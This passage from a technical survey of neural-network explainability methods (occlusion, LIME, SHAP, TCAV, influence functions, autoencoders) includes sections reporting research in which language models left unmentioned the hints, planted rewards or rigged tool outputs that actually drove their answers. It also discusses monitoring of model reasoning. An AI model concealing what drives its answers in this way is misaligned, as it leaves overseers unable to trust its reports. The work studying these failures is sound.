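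## Feature importance from removing inputs and fitting simple models

A more direct test than the gradient is to remove an input, rerun the network and see how the score changes. Most methods that do this need only the network's inputs and outputs.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing methods differ in only three choices: how to remove features, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the changes. Any combination of these choices is possible, and Covert and colleagues used new combinations to create more than 60 further methods.

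These methods usually measure how removing an input changes the model's score, but some measure the change in its error instead, which can lead to the opposite conclusion about an input. Suppose the three-input network receives (0, 0, 1), a photograph of a fence without a horse. The correct score is 0. The fence raises the score from 0 to 0.2, so it counts as evidence for "horse". It also raises the squared error from 0 to 0.04, so a method that measures error would show that the fence made the prediction worse.

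A summary is necessary because d features can be present or absent in 2^d combinations, or eight for the three-input network. In the formulas below, v(S) is the score when only the features in set S are present.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the fall in the score:

φ_i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

For the three-input network this gives (0, 0, 0.2), the same as the gradient, because x1 and x2 can each replace the other. Covert and colleagues warn that this can leave a group of related features with almost no credit. Adding each feature on its own to the baseline gives too much credit instead. The result is (1, 1, 0.2), which adds up to 2.2 although the score is only 1.2.

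For images, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across the picture and recording the classifier's output at each position. The probability of the right class dropped sharply when the square covered the object. The result can depend on the size of the square. A small square might hide only a horse's head, which would leave the score unchanged if the legs were enough to identify the horse, while a larger one could hide both. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and recommends 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps, which is a judgement about the maps' appearance rather than their faithfulness.

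### Learned and random masks

An algorithm can also search for the region to remove. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and use gradient descent to minimise

λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f(x with mask m)

The first term penalises deletion, so the result should be a small region whose removal greatly lowers the score. This is called the deletion game. In the preservation game, the algorithm looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high.

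In the three-input network with λ = 0.3, deleting x1 and x2 adds a penalty of 0.6 and leaves a score of 0.2, for a total of 0.8. Deleting nothing gives 1.2 and deleting everything gives 0.9, so the best mask correctly marks x1 and x2 together. But the best mask deletes all three inputs when λ = 0.1 and none when λ = 0.6. With λ = 0.3, the preservation game keeps only x1 or only x2, and the result doesn't show that the other would have worked equally well.

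*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need to choose λ. Its algorithm fixes the mask's area, finds the highest-scoring mask of that area, and then looks for the smallest area that reaches a chosen score.

This search can also find masks that fool the network instead of removing evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, the mask added fine swirls around the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole. They reduced the problem by blurring regions instead of filling them with a flat colour, keeping the mask smooth and coarse, and shifting it slightly at random during the search. Anyone can check a mask by editing the picture, which is an advantage of the method. On a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but hiding the bumper raised the score for "truck"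 from 0.717 to 0.850. Hiding the part marked by the learned mask lowered the score substantially.

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks and needs no gradient. To make each mask, it switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, softening the edges of the cells, and shifts it by a random amount. A pixel's importance is roughly the classifier's average score over the masks that leave it visible. In one example, a classifier detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

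For the three-input network, averaging the scores over all the masks that keep each input gives (1.1, 1.1, 0.95). These numbers are useful only for ranking, because a fourth input that the network ignored would still get 0.85, the average of all eight scores. Subtracting the average score when the input is absent would give the ignored input zero, and gives the other three (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value.

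### LIME and the width of its kernel

LIME fits a simple model to the scores instead of averaging them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They make many copies with random parts removed and fit a weighted sum g to the resulting scores by minimising

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

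Here z is an altered input, z′ records which parts of the original input x remain in z, and D is the distance between z and x. The kernel π gives more weight to altered inputs closer to x, and its width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

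The three-input network shows how much depends on the kernel. If all eight masks have equal weight, the best fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.2·z3

where each z is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent. If only the masks that remove at most one input have any weight, the best fit is g = 1.0 + 0.2·z3. LIME's own kernel gives results between these extremes. With the ordinary straight-line distance for D and each mask used once, the weights come out as follows:

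| Kernel width σ | Weight for x1 and for x2 | Weight for x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The most important input is x3 when the width is below about 0.85, but x1 and x2 are most important at larger widths, and nothing in the network determines which width is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the simple model fits the altered copies. A poor fit is a useful warning that the network is far from linear near the input, but knowing the fit would not help users choose a width here. The equal-weight fit misses each of the eight scores by 0.25. The narrow fit matches its four scores exactly but does not show that x1 and x2 matter.

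The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, a list of patches can't show that the tint was the reason.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

With d features, the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set that does not contain i. In the three-input network, whichever of x1 and x2 comes first raises the score by 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the six orders, so each receives 0.5. x3 always adds 0.2. The result, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), is the same as with integrated gradients.

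Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer Shapley values, which they call SHAP values when applied to models in this way. They prove that, for a given definition of absence, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy completeness, give nothing to missing features, and are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

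They also found the kernel that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. KernelSHAP gives a mask with s of the d features present the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite when every feature is present or every feature is absent, which forces g to match the score exactly at the input and at the baseline. With three inputs, the other six masks each have a weight of 1/3.

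Covert and colleagues show that the same regression produces other methods when the kernel changes. Weighting only the nearest masks gives occlusion, and weighting all masks equally gives Banzhaf values. Banzhaf and Shapley values agree for the three-input network because no more than two of its inputs interact. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each Shapley value is 1/3 but each Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

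Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's usual kernel as a heuristic that can violate completeness or consistency. But their own kernel weights a mask that removes nearly every input as heavily as one that removes almost none, so the resulting explanation is hardly local. An analyst who wants to know how the model behaves near one photograph has some reason to prefer LIME, provided they report the kernel width.

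### Cost and sampling noise

For d inputs, occlusion needs only d + 1 runs of the network, but exact Shapley values need 2^d in general. That is 8 runs for the three-input network and about 563 trillion for the 49 cells of RISE's grid. Developers therefore sample the combinations, so the explanation varies each time it is computed. A single random order of the inputs credits x1 in the three-input network with either 0 or 1. An average over 100 random orders typically misses the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP, which estimates all the attributions together, needs fewer runs of the network for similar accuracy.

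Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found background noise in some maps. Fong and Vedaldi's search takes 300 steps, each of which requires computing a gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier. Some methods avoid this repeated computation by training a second network to produce the explanation in one pass, but that network's errors carry over into the explanation.

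### Rules that guarantee an output

An anchor is a rule that is sufficient for a prediction, meaning that if the features in the rule keep their values, changing the others almost never changes the output. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, presents an algorithm that finds such rules for any black box, with a high probability that each rule is as reliable as required. Their earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), distinguishes precision, which is how accurately people can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation, from coverage, which is how often people think they can do so.

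Suppose again that the three-input network labels a photograph "horse" when the score is above 0.5, and that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule "x1 = 1" then guarantees the label and covers half of all inputs. The rule "x3 = 1" is right only 75 per cent of the time, so it would fail a 95 per cent requirement. Unlike a list of weights, an anchor clearly specifies where it applies. But "x2 = 1" is an equally good anchor, and a user who sees only one of the two could wrongly conclude that its input is necessary.

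The Alan Turing Institute lists several practical drawbacks of the algorithm. It has to divide continuous quantities into ranges, which creates arbitrary thresholds, and it needs many samples to check each rule. If the required precision is too high, it may find no rule.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so every method has to replace it with something. There are three main options. In the formulas, x_S stands for the values of the remaining features, and X for an item drawn at random from the data.

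- **Fixed reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, r). The removed features take set values r, such as zeros or grey pixels.
- **Random replacement:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The removed features take the values they have in random items from the data, and the method averages the scores.
- **Conditional values:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The method averages only over items that share the remaining features' values.

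Sarpong and Commey point out that random replacement and conditional values agree only when the features are independent. To see how they differ, suppose that x1 (a head) and x2 (legs) are both 1 in half of the photographs and both 0 in the other half. One model computes x1. Another computes 6·x1 − 5·x2. The two give the same score on every photograph in the data. Their Shapley values at (1, 1) are:

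| Model | Fixed reference (0, 0) | Random replacement | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 6·x1 − 5·x2 | (6, −5) | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Random replacement correctly assigns zero attribution to x2 in the first model, which never uses it. But it does so by running the model on (1, 0), a head without legs, and (0, 1), legs without a head, which never occur in the data. The second model returns 6 and −5 on these inputs, but only 0 or 1 on real photographs. Its large attributions therefore describe behaviour that training had no examples to correct. A fixed reference can also produce unrealistic inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background could lead a classifier to predict "balloon".

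Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they give x2 half the credit in a model that doesn't use it, because seeing the legs is enough to know there is a head. This would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether a model used race, because race could receive credit merely for being correlated with something the model does use.

Covert and colleagues favour conditional values because they prove that no other way of removing features is consistent with both the model and the data distribution under the ordinary rules of probability. This is a good reason to use conditional values for measuring what information each feature provides, but a weaker one for identifying which inputs the model's calculation uses. Random replacement is more suitable for that second purpose.

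Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Lundberg and Lee use them to define SHAP values, but KernelSHAP treats the features as independent and uses random replacement instead. Covert and colleagues report that random replacement is also the default in the SHAP software. Two analysts can therefore publish different quantities for the same prediction and call both "SHAP values."

For images, a common compromise is to blur the removed region, though a large, smooth object such as a mountain can still be visible. Another is to fill the region with realistic content from a generative model. Covert and colleagues cite experiments by Agarwal and Nguyen in which this improved occlusion, LIME and learned masks on numerous measures. A developer can also train the network from the start on inputs with missing parts, so that it learns to treat a zero as "unknown", but this cannot help explain an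 existing network.

### From single outputs to the whole model

One way to explain a whole model is to average its local attributions over a dataset, but opposite effects can then cancel out. If a fence raises the score by 0.2 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 in the rest, its average attribution is 0. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.2 but doesn't show the direction of the effect. Neither average identifies the photographs in which the fence raised the score, and a feature that decides a few rare cases can have a value near 0 in both.

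Ribeiro and colleagues instead show people a small set of individual explanations. An algorithm chooses explanations that are representative and don't repeat one another. This keeps the detail of each case, but people still have to generalise from a few examples, and the algorithm may leave out an unusual case that matters.

Other methods measure importance over the whole dataset directly, using the average error. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values among the items and records how much the error rises. SAGE calculates Shapley values for the average error, and Covert and colleagues show that these equal the average of the local Shapley values for the error on each item. This average measures how much a feature reduces the error, rather than how much it changes the model's scores. A feature can change many scores and still receive little or no credit if the changes improve predictions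 about as often as they worsen them.

### Language models

To explain a language model's answer, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the probability of the whole response as the score. They score each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt by

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

One way to make a token unknown is to average over every token that could replace it, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This gives conditional values, which a language model is unusually well suited to compute because it already estimates those probabilities. But computing them exactly is slow because the average covers the model's entire vocabulary.

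A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were unknown. Given a prompt that began with "Passage", one small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question about a space probe. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and when the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent. They tested eight models, none with more than about 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models or long texts.

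In her master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) adapts LIME. Her method changes the prompt many times, measures how far the distribution of outputs moves, and fits a weighted sum to those distances. It needs no access to a model's internals, so she could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5. The weights show which words change the output but not how they change it, because the method measures only the distance.

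Every altered input requires another call to the model, so the amount of computation is again an obstacle. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, used ten datasets to test three language models on deciding whether two records described the same thing. Methods that altered the records, including one based on LIME, gave much more trustworthy explanations than the models' own accounts of their answers, but required computation that Teofili and colleagues call prohibitive. They therefore used the models' accounts only to suggest which features to alter first. This kept the explanations about as good and reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten.

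## Explanations by examples, concepts, inner steps, training data and words

Someone refused a loan may want to know what would have changed the decision more than how much each input mattered. A developer may want to know which training photographs led a network to rely on fences. Other algorithms provide these kinds of explanations, in the form of an altered input, a concept, a trace of the network's steps, a list of training items or a text.

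### Counterfactuals and generated inputs

To find a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), on condition that the decision for x′ differs from the decision for x

where d measures the size of the change. Li and colleagues note that most algorithms either minimise the total change or limit how many features change.

Suppose the three-input network now needs a score of at least 0.9, instead of just over 0.5, to label a photograph "horse". If the algorithm can only switch inputs off, the counterfactual for (1, 1, 1) is still (0, 0, 1). The counterfactual shows that x1 and x2 matter together, although occlusion gave them no credit.

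If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the answer depends on d. When d is the sum of the changes, the smallest change that reaches 0.9 lowers x1 and x2 by 1.3 in total, so (0, 0.7, 1) and (0.35, 0.35, 1) are equally good. When d is the straight-line distance, the best answer is about (0.36, 0.36, 0.87), which changes all three inputs. A user who sees only one of these answers could easily mistake it for the only way to change the decision.

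The altered input may also be unrealistic. Teofili and colleagues describe CERTA, an algorithm for explaining models that decide whether two database records refer to the same thing. To make altered inputs more realistic, CERTA finds a real record that leads to the opposite decision and copies its values into the original record until the decision flips. By repeating this with many records, it estimates how often changing a field was necessary for a flip and how often changing a set of fields was sufficient. The altered record can still be odd, such as one that combines one camera's name with another camera's sensor.

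A similar search can produce an adversarial example, which differs from a counterfactual explanation in that the network's new decision is wrong. When x1 and x2 fall to 0, the photograph no longer shows a horse, so the network is right to change its label. But if they fall to 0.36 and this only makes the head and legs fainter, the photograph still shows a horse and the new label is an error. A change too slight to see, as in most adversarial images, is a poor explanation, so an algorithm that looks for counterfactual images needs some way to avoid such changes.

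Activation maximisation doesn't start from an input that someone wants explained. It constructs one that the network rates very highly for a class c, by following the gradient to maximise

log p(c | x) − λ·‖x‖²

where p is the network's probability for the class and the second term penalises extreme values. The result is a kind of prototype, though an artificial one, unlike ProtoPNet's.

The three-input network shows how misleading such an input can be. When the score replaces the log probability, the best input is (0.5, 0.5, 1) for λ = 0.1 and (0.5, 0.5, 10) for λ = 0.01. Raising x1 and x2 above 0.5 doesn't increase the score, because their combined effect is already at its maximum, but raising x3 does. With λ = 0.01, the best input for "horse" is therefore mostly fence, although the fence contributes only 0.2 of the score of 1.2 at (1, 1, 1). The picture correctly shows that the fence counts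 as evidence but greatly exaggerates its role. Other penalties can produce more natural pictures, but those pictures then partly reflect the penalty.

### Concept directions

TCAV first compares photographs of a concept with random ones to find the concept's direction v in the hidden activations h. For each photograph x of the class, it then calculates the derivative of the score in that direction:

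s(x) = ∇_h f(x) · v

TCAV score = (photographs of the class with s(x) > 0) / (all photographs of the class)

In the three-input network, the hidden activations are h1 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x3), and the score is 1 − h1 + 0.2·h2. The gradient of the score with respect to (h1, h2) is (−1, 0.2). If the photographs of fences differ from the random ones only in h2, the direction for "fence" is (0, 1) and s is 0.2 for every photograph. For "horse parts", the direction is (−1, 0) and s is 1. The TCAV score is the percentage of photographs for which s is positive, whatever its size, so both concepts score 100 per cent even though "horse parts" has five times the effect of "fence".

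The choice of photographs can reverse the conclusion. Suppose every photograph in the fence collection also shows a horse, and the random photographs show neither. The direction for "fence" could then be (−1, 1)/√2. If a fence lowers the network's score, so that the gradient is (−1, −0.2), the derivative is (1 − 0.2)/√2, about 0.57, and TCAV would count fences as raising the score in every photograph. To catch this error, an analyst would have to notice what else the fence photographs had in common. TCAV also cannot find concepts that the analyst did not test.

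### Decision trees, autoencoder features and circuits

To show a path from input to output, a developer can run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the network's outputs instead of the true labels. A small tree is enough for the three-input network with a threshold of 0.9 and inputs of 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the tree's label is "horse". If not, the label depends on whether x2 is 1. The tree's label matches the network's for all eight inputs.

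A tree that tests x2 first does equally well, but neither tree follows the network's computation, which starts by adding x1 and x2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations, layer by layer. The trees are only behaviourally faithful. With inputs between 0 and 1, they would lose some of that faithfulness too, because the network's boundary slopes, and a tree that tests one input at a time can follow a slope only in small steps. A tree with enough steps to follow it closely could be too large to read.

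Sparse autoencoders start from the network's own activations. They approximate an activation vector h as

h ≈ b + a1·d1 + a2·d2 + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions in the dictionary, and the a's measure how active each feature is, with most of them zero. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, which doesn't show how it affects the output.

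Attribution methods could in principle supply the missing information. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from autoencoder features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to score the features. To find the features' real effects, they changed 116 of them one at a time inside the language model and measured how each change shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

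SHAP was moderately good at ranking features by the size of their effect, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the other. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed could not reproduce even the result for size when they repeated the test on random samples of 20 features. SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

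The failure to predict direction may not be due to SHAP itself. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be small and its sign nearly random. The classifier's weights alone did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41, and SHAP values for single sentences did better than the averages. Another possible reason is that SHAP explained the classifiers, while the experiment measured the language model, which may use the features differently.

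In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, or removed a sentence's sentiment by deleting the one word that expressed it. SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying which features had changed after an addition, but only 0.52 after a deletion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

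Autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team got mainly negative results when it tried them on a variety of tasks, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. If people can already understand most units, as Cammarata argues, they may not need a second model to make sense of them.

An attribution graph, one form of circuit tracing, uses gradients to estimate how much each autoencoder feature affected a particular output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies one to a case where Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, an "ends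 in 91" feature was already active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The model had apparently computed the answer before it called the tool.

A graph like this explains one output, and it includes any errors the autoencoder introduced. Researchers can check it by changing a component and observing the result. Gao and colleagues consider such interventions more faithful than other post-hoc methods, but find the results so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

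### Influence functions

The direct way to find out how a training item affected a prediction would be to remove it, retrain the network and compare the errors, but this would take a full training run for every item. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of giving one item z slightly more weight:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the error on an item, and the gradients are taken with respect to the trained network's weights. The last term, ∇L(z), shows which way the training item z pulls the weights. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which measure how sharply that error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts the pull into a shift in the weights, which is larger where the error curves less. The first term converts that shift into a change in the error on the test item. If the result is negative,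 z helped the prediction, and if it is positive, z harmed it. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates how the test error would change if z were removed from the n training items.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every input. Training it on the values 1, 2 and 6 with the error ½(θ − y)² gives θ = 3 and H = 1. The gradient of the error is 3 − 4 = −1 for a test value of 4, and 3 − 6 = −3 for the training value 6. The influence is −(−1)·1·(−3) = −3, so the 6 helped, and the formula predicts that removing it would raise the test error by 3/3 = 1. Retraining without it gives θ = 1.5 and raises the test error from 0.5 to 3.125, an increase of 2.625. The estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true value, because removing a third of the data is a large change. It would be much closer with thousands of training items.

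More data does not solve the problem in deep networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop earlier, and deep networks have many directions in which the error is flat. The analyst must then add a constant to H to get a usable inverse, and the choice of constant affects the answer. H is also enormous, with about 15 quadrillion entries for GPT-2 Small.

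Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence-function estimates with actual retraining. They found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and the accuracy varied with the test item and with how the network had been trained. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often fail to predict what a network would have learned if retrained from scratch without a given training item. The estimates do predict fairly well how the existing network would change if developers adjusted it to fit that item less well while keeping its other outputs close to what they were, which is useful for finding mislabelled items.

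Newer estimators avoid or approximate the Hessian. TracIn, by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), uses copies of the network saved during training and adds up

Σ_t η_t · ∇L(z, θ_t) · ∇L(z_test, θ_t)

where θ_t are the weights in copy t and η_t is the size of the training steps at that point. Two items score highly together if a step that reduces the error on one also tends to reduce it on the other. TRAK, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), compresses the gradients and averages the results over several trained networks, which makes them depend less on the accidents of one training run. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) kept the original formula but approximated H well enough to apply it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size, nobody can afford to check many of the estimates by retraining.

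### Training records

A simpler way to learn about the training data is to record how the network handles each item during training. Li and colleagues describe three measures of this kind.

A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an item correctly at one training step and wrongly at the next. Items that the network learns and never forgets tend to have obvious features of their class, while those it forgets most often are ambiguous or mislabelled.

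Dataset cartography uses the probability p_e that the network gives an item's label after each of E passes through the data. It calculates the average, called confidence, and the standard deviation, called variability:

μ = (1/E) · Σ_e p_e

σ = √[ (1/E) · Σ_e (p_e − μ)² ]

Items with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous.

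The area under the margin (AUM) compares the score z_y for the item's label with the highest score for any other class, averaged over T passes:

AUM = (1/T) · Σ_t [ z_y(t) − max_{i≠y} z_i(t) ]

Here are three invented photographs, all labelled "horse", in a two-class problem with four passes:

| Photograph | Probability of "horse" after each pass | Forgetting events | Confidence | Variability | AUM |
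|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| Half-hidden horse | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Cow with the wrong label | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −1.86 |

The cow has no forgetting events because the network never learned its label, so counting these events does not distinguish it from the clear horse. Confidence and AUM separate the two easily. But a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed could have the same scores as the cow, so deleting every item with a low AUM might remove the only examples of that breed. Unlike influence functions, these measures also do not try to connect training items to particular outputs.

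### Language models explaining themselves

A language model can explain its output in plain words. Li and colleagues describe models trained to produce an explanation with each prediction, which required example explanations in the training data. Current models can produce explanations on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text reasons for an answer from chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes step by step before it answers. Either kind of explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

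In tests on matching records, Teofili and colleagues asked the models to score each feature and propose a change that would flip the decision, deliberately without telling them how to work out the scores. The answers often changed with the wording of the prompt and fitted poorly with the changes that flipped decisions. When asked how they had arrived at the scores, the models described different and largely inconsistent procedures.

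Reasoning written before the answer could be more faithful, because the model can use it to reach the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

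Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case from 2026. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that included a line of code rewarding even numbers. Without the line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They warn that this behaviour is sensitive to the exact prompt, but the comparison shows that the unmentioned reward determined the model's answer.

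Shah and Farquhar accept that written reasoning is often unfaithful, but argue that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the reasoning to get the answer. On a task too hard to do without writing out the steps, the text has to contain information that the model uses. People may not be able to understand that information, though in practice models still mostly reason in ordinary language. Both kinds of evidence fit this view, since a model doesn't need written steps to copy a hint or choose an even number.

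The argument covers fewer tasks as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Turning activations into text

A model's hidden activations may contain information that the model leaves out of its own explanation. The Jacobian lens uses averaged gradients to read out concepts from a model's intermediate layers, but some positions in a text are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In early tests, this version found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

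Other tools produce whole sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training requires a dataset of activations paired with questions and correct answers, which researchers can build only for information they already know how to label.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do without such labels. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

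‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This standard does not require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary texts. After this first stage, the reconstructions usually captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent after full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the share only slightly, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.

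The descriptions can be useful even when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Its descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it, as though the model had taken the user for a native speaker of it. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

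They also tested whether the model uses what the descriptions mention. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed the related words to match, rebuilt the activation and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often. That result is more convincing because the edit did not contain the resulting answer.

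The main weakness of the descriptions is their substantial rate of false claims, which more training did not reduce. For a text about Korean historical records, one set of descriptions named a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several positions in a text were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends, and those claims matter most for safety.

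In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic runs monitors in production that are partly based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

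## Measuring faithfulness

Nobody can check a heatmap of a large network against a known correct answer. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a model would have no need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test what should happen if the explanation is correct. For example, if a heatmap marks the pixels that a network relies on, covering those pixels should lower the network's score.

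Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has nine measures of faithfulness and two randomisation tests, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026). The toolkit also measures how stable explanations are and how well they match regions that people have marked, but an explanation can do well on both without being faithful.

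### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one after another, most relevant first, and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. If the explanation ranks the features u1, u2, …, ud, then

Deletion = Σ_i f(x without u1, …, ui)

Insertion = Σ_i f(baseline with u1, …, ui restored)

where i runs from 1 to d. A good explanation should have a low deletion total, because the score collapses early, and a high insertion total. Some researchers remove the least relevant features first and expect the score to stay high. With the same replacement values, this test uses the same inputs as insertion, in reverse.

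For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), the gradient ranks x3 first, while integrated gradients ranks x1 and x2 first. The table also includes an order that matches neither ranking.

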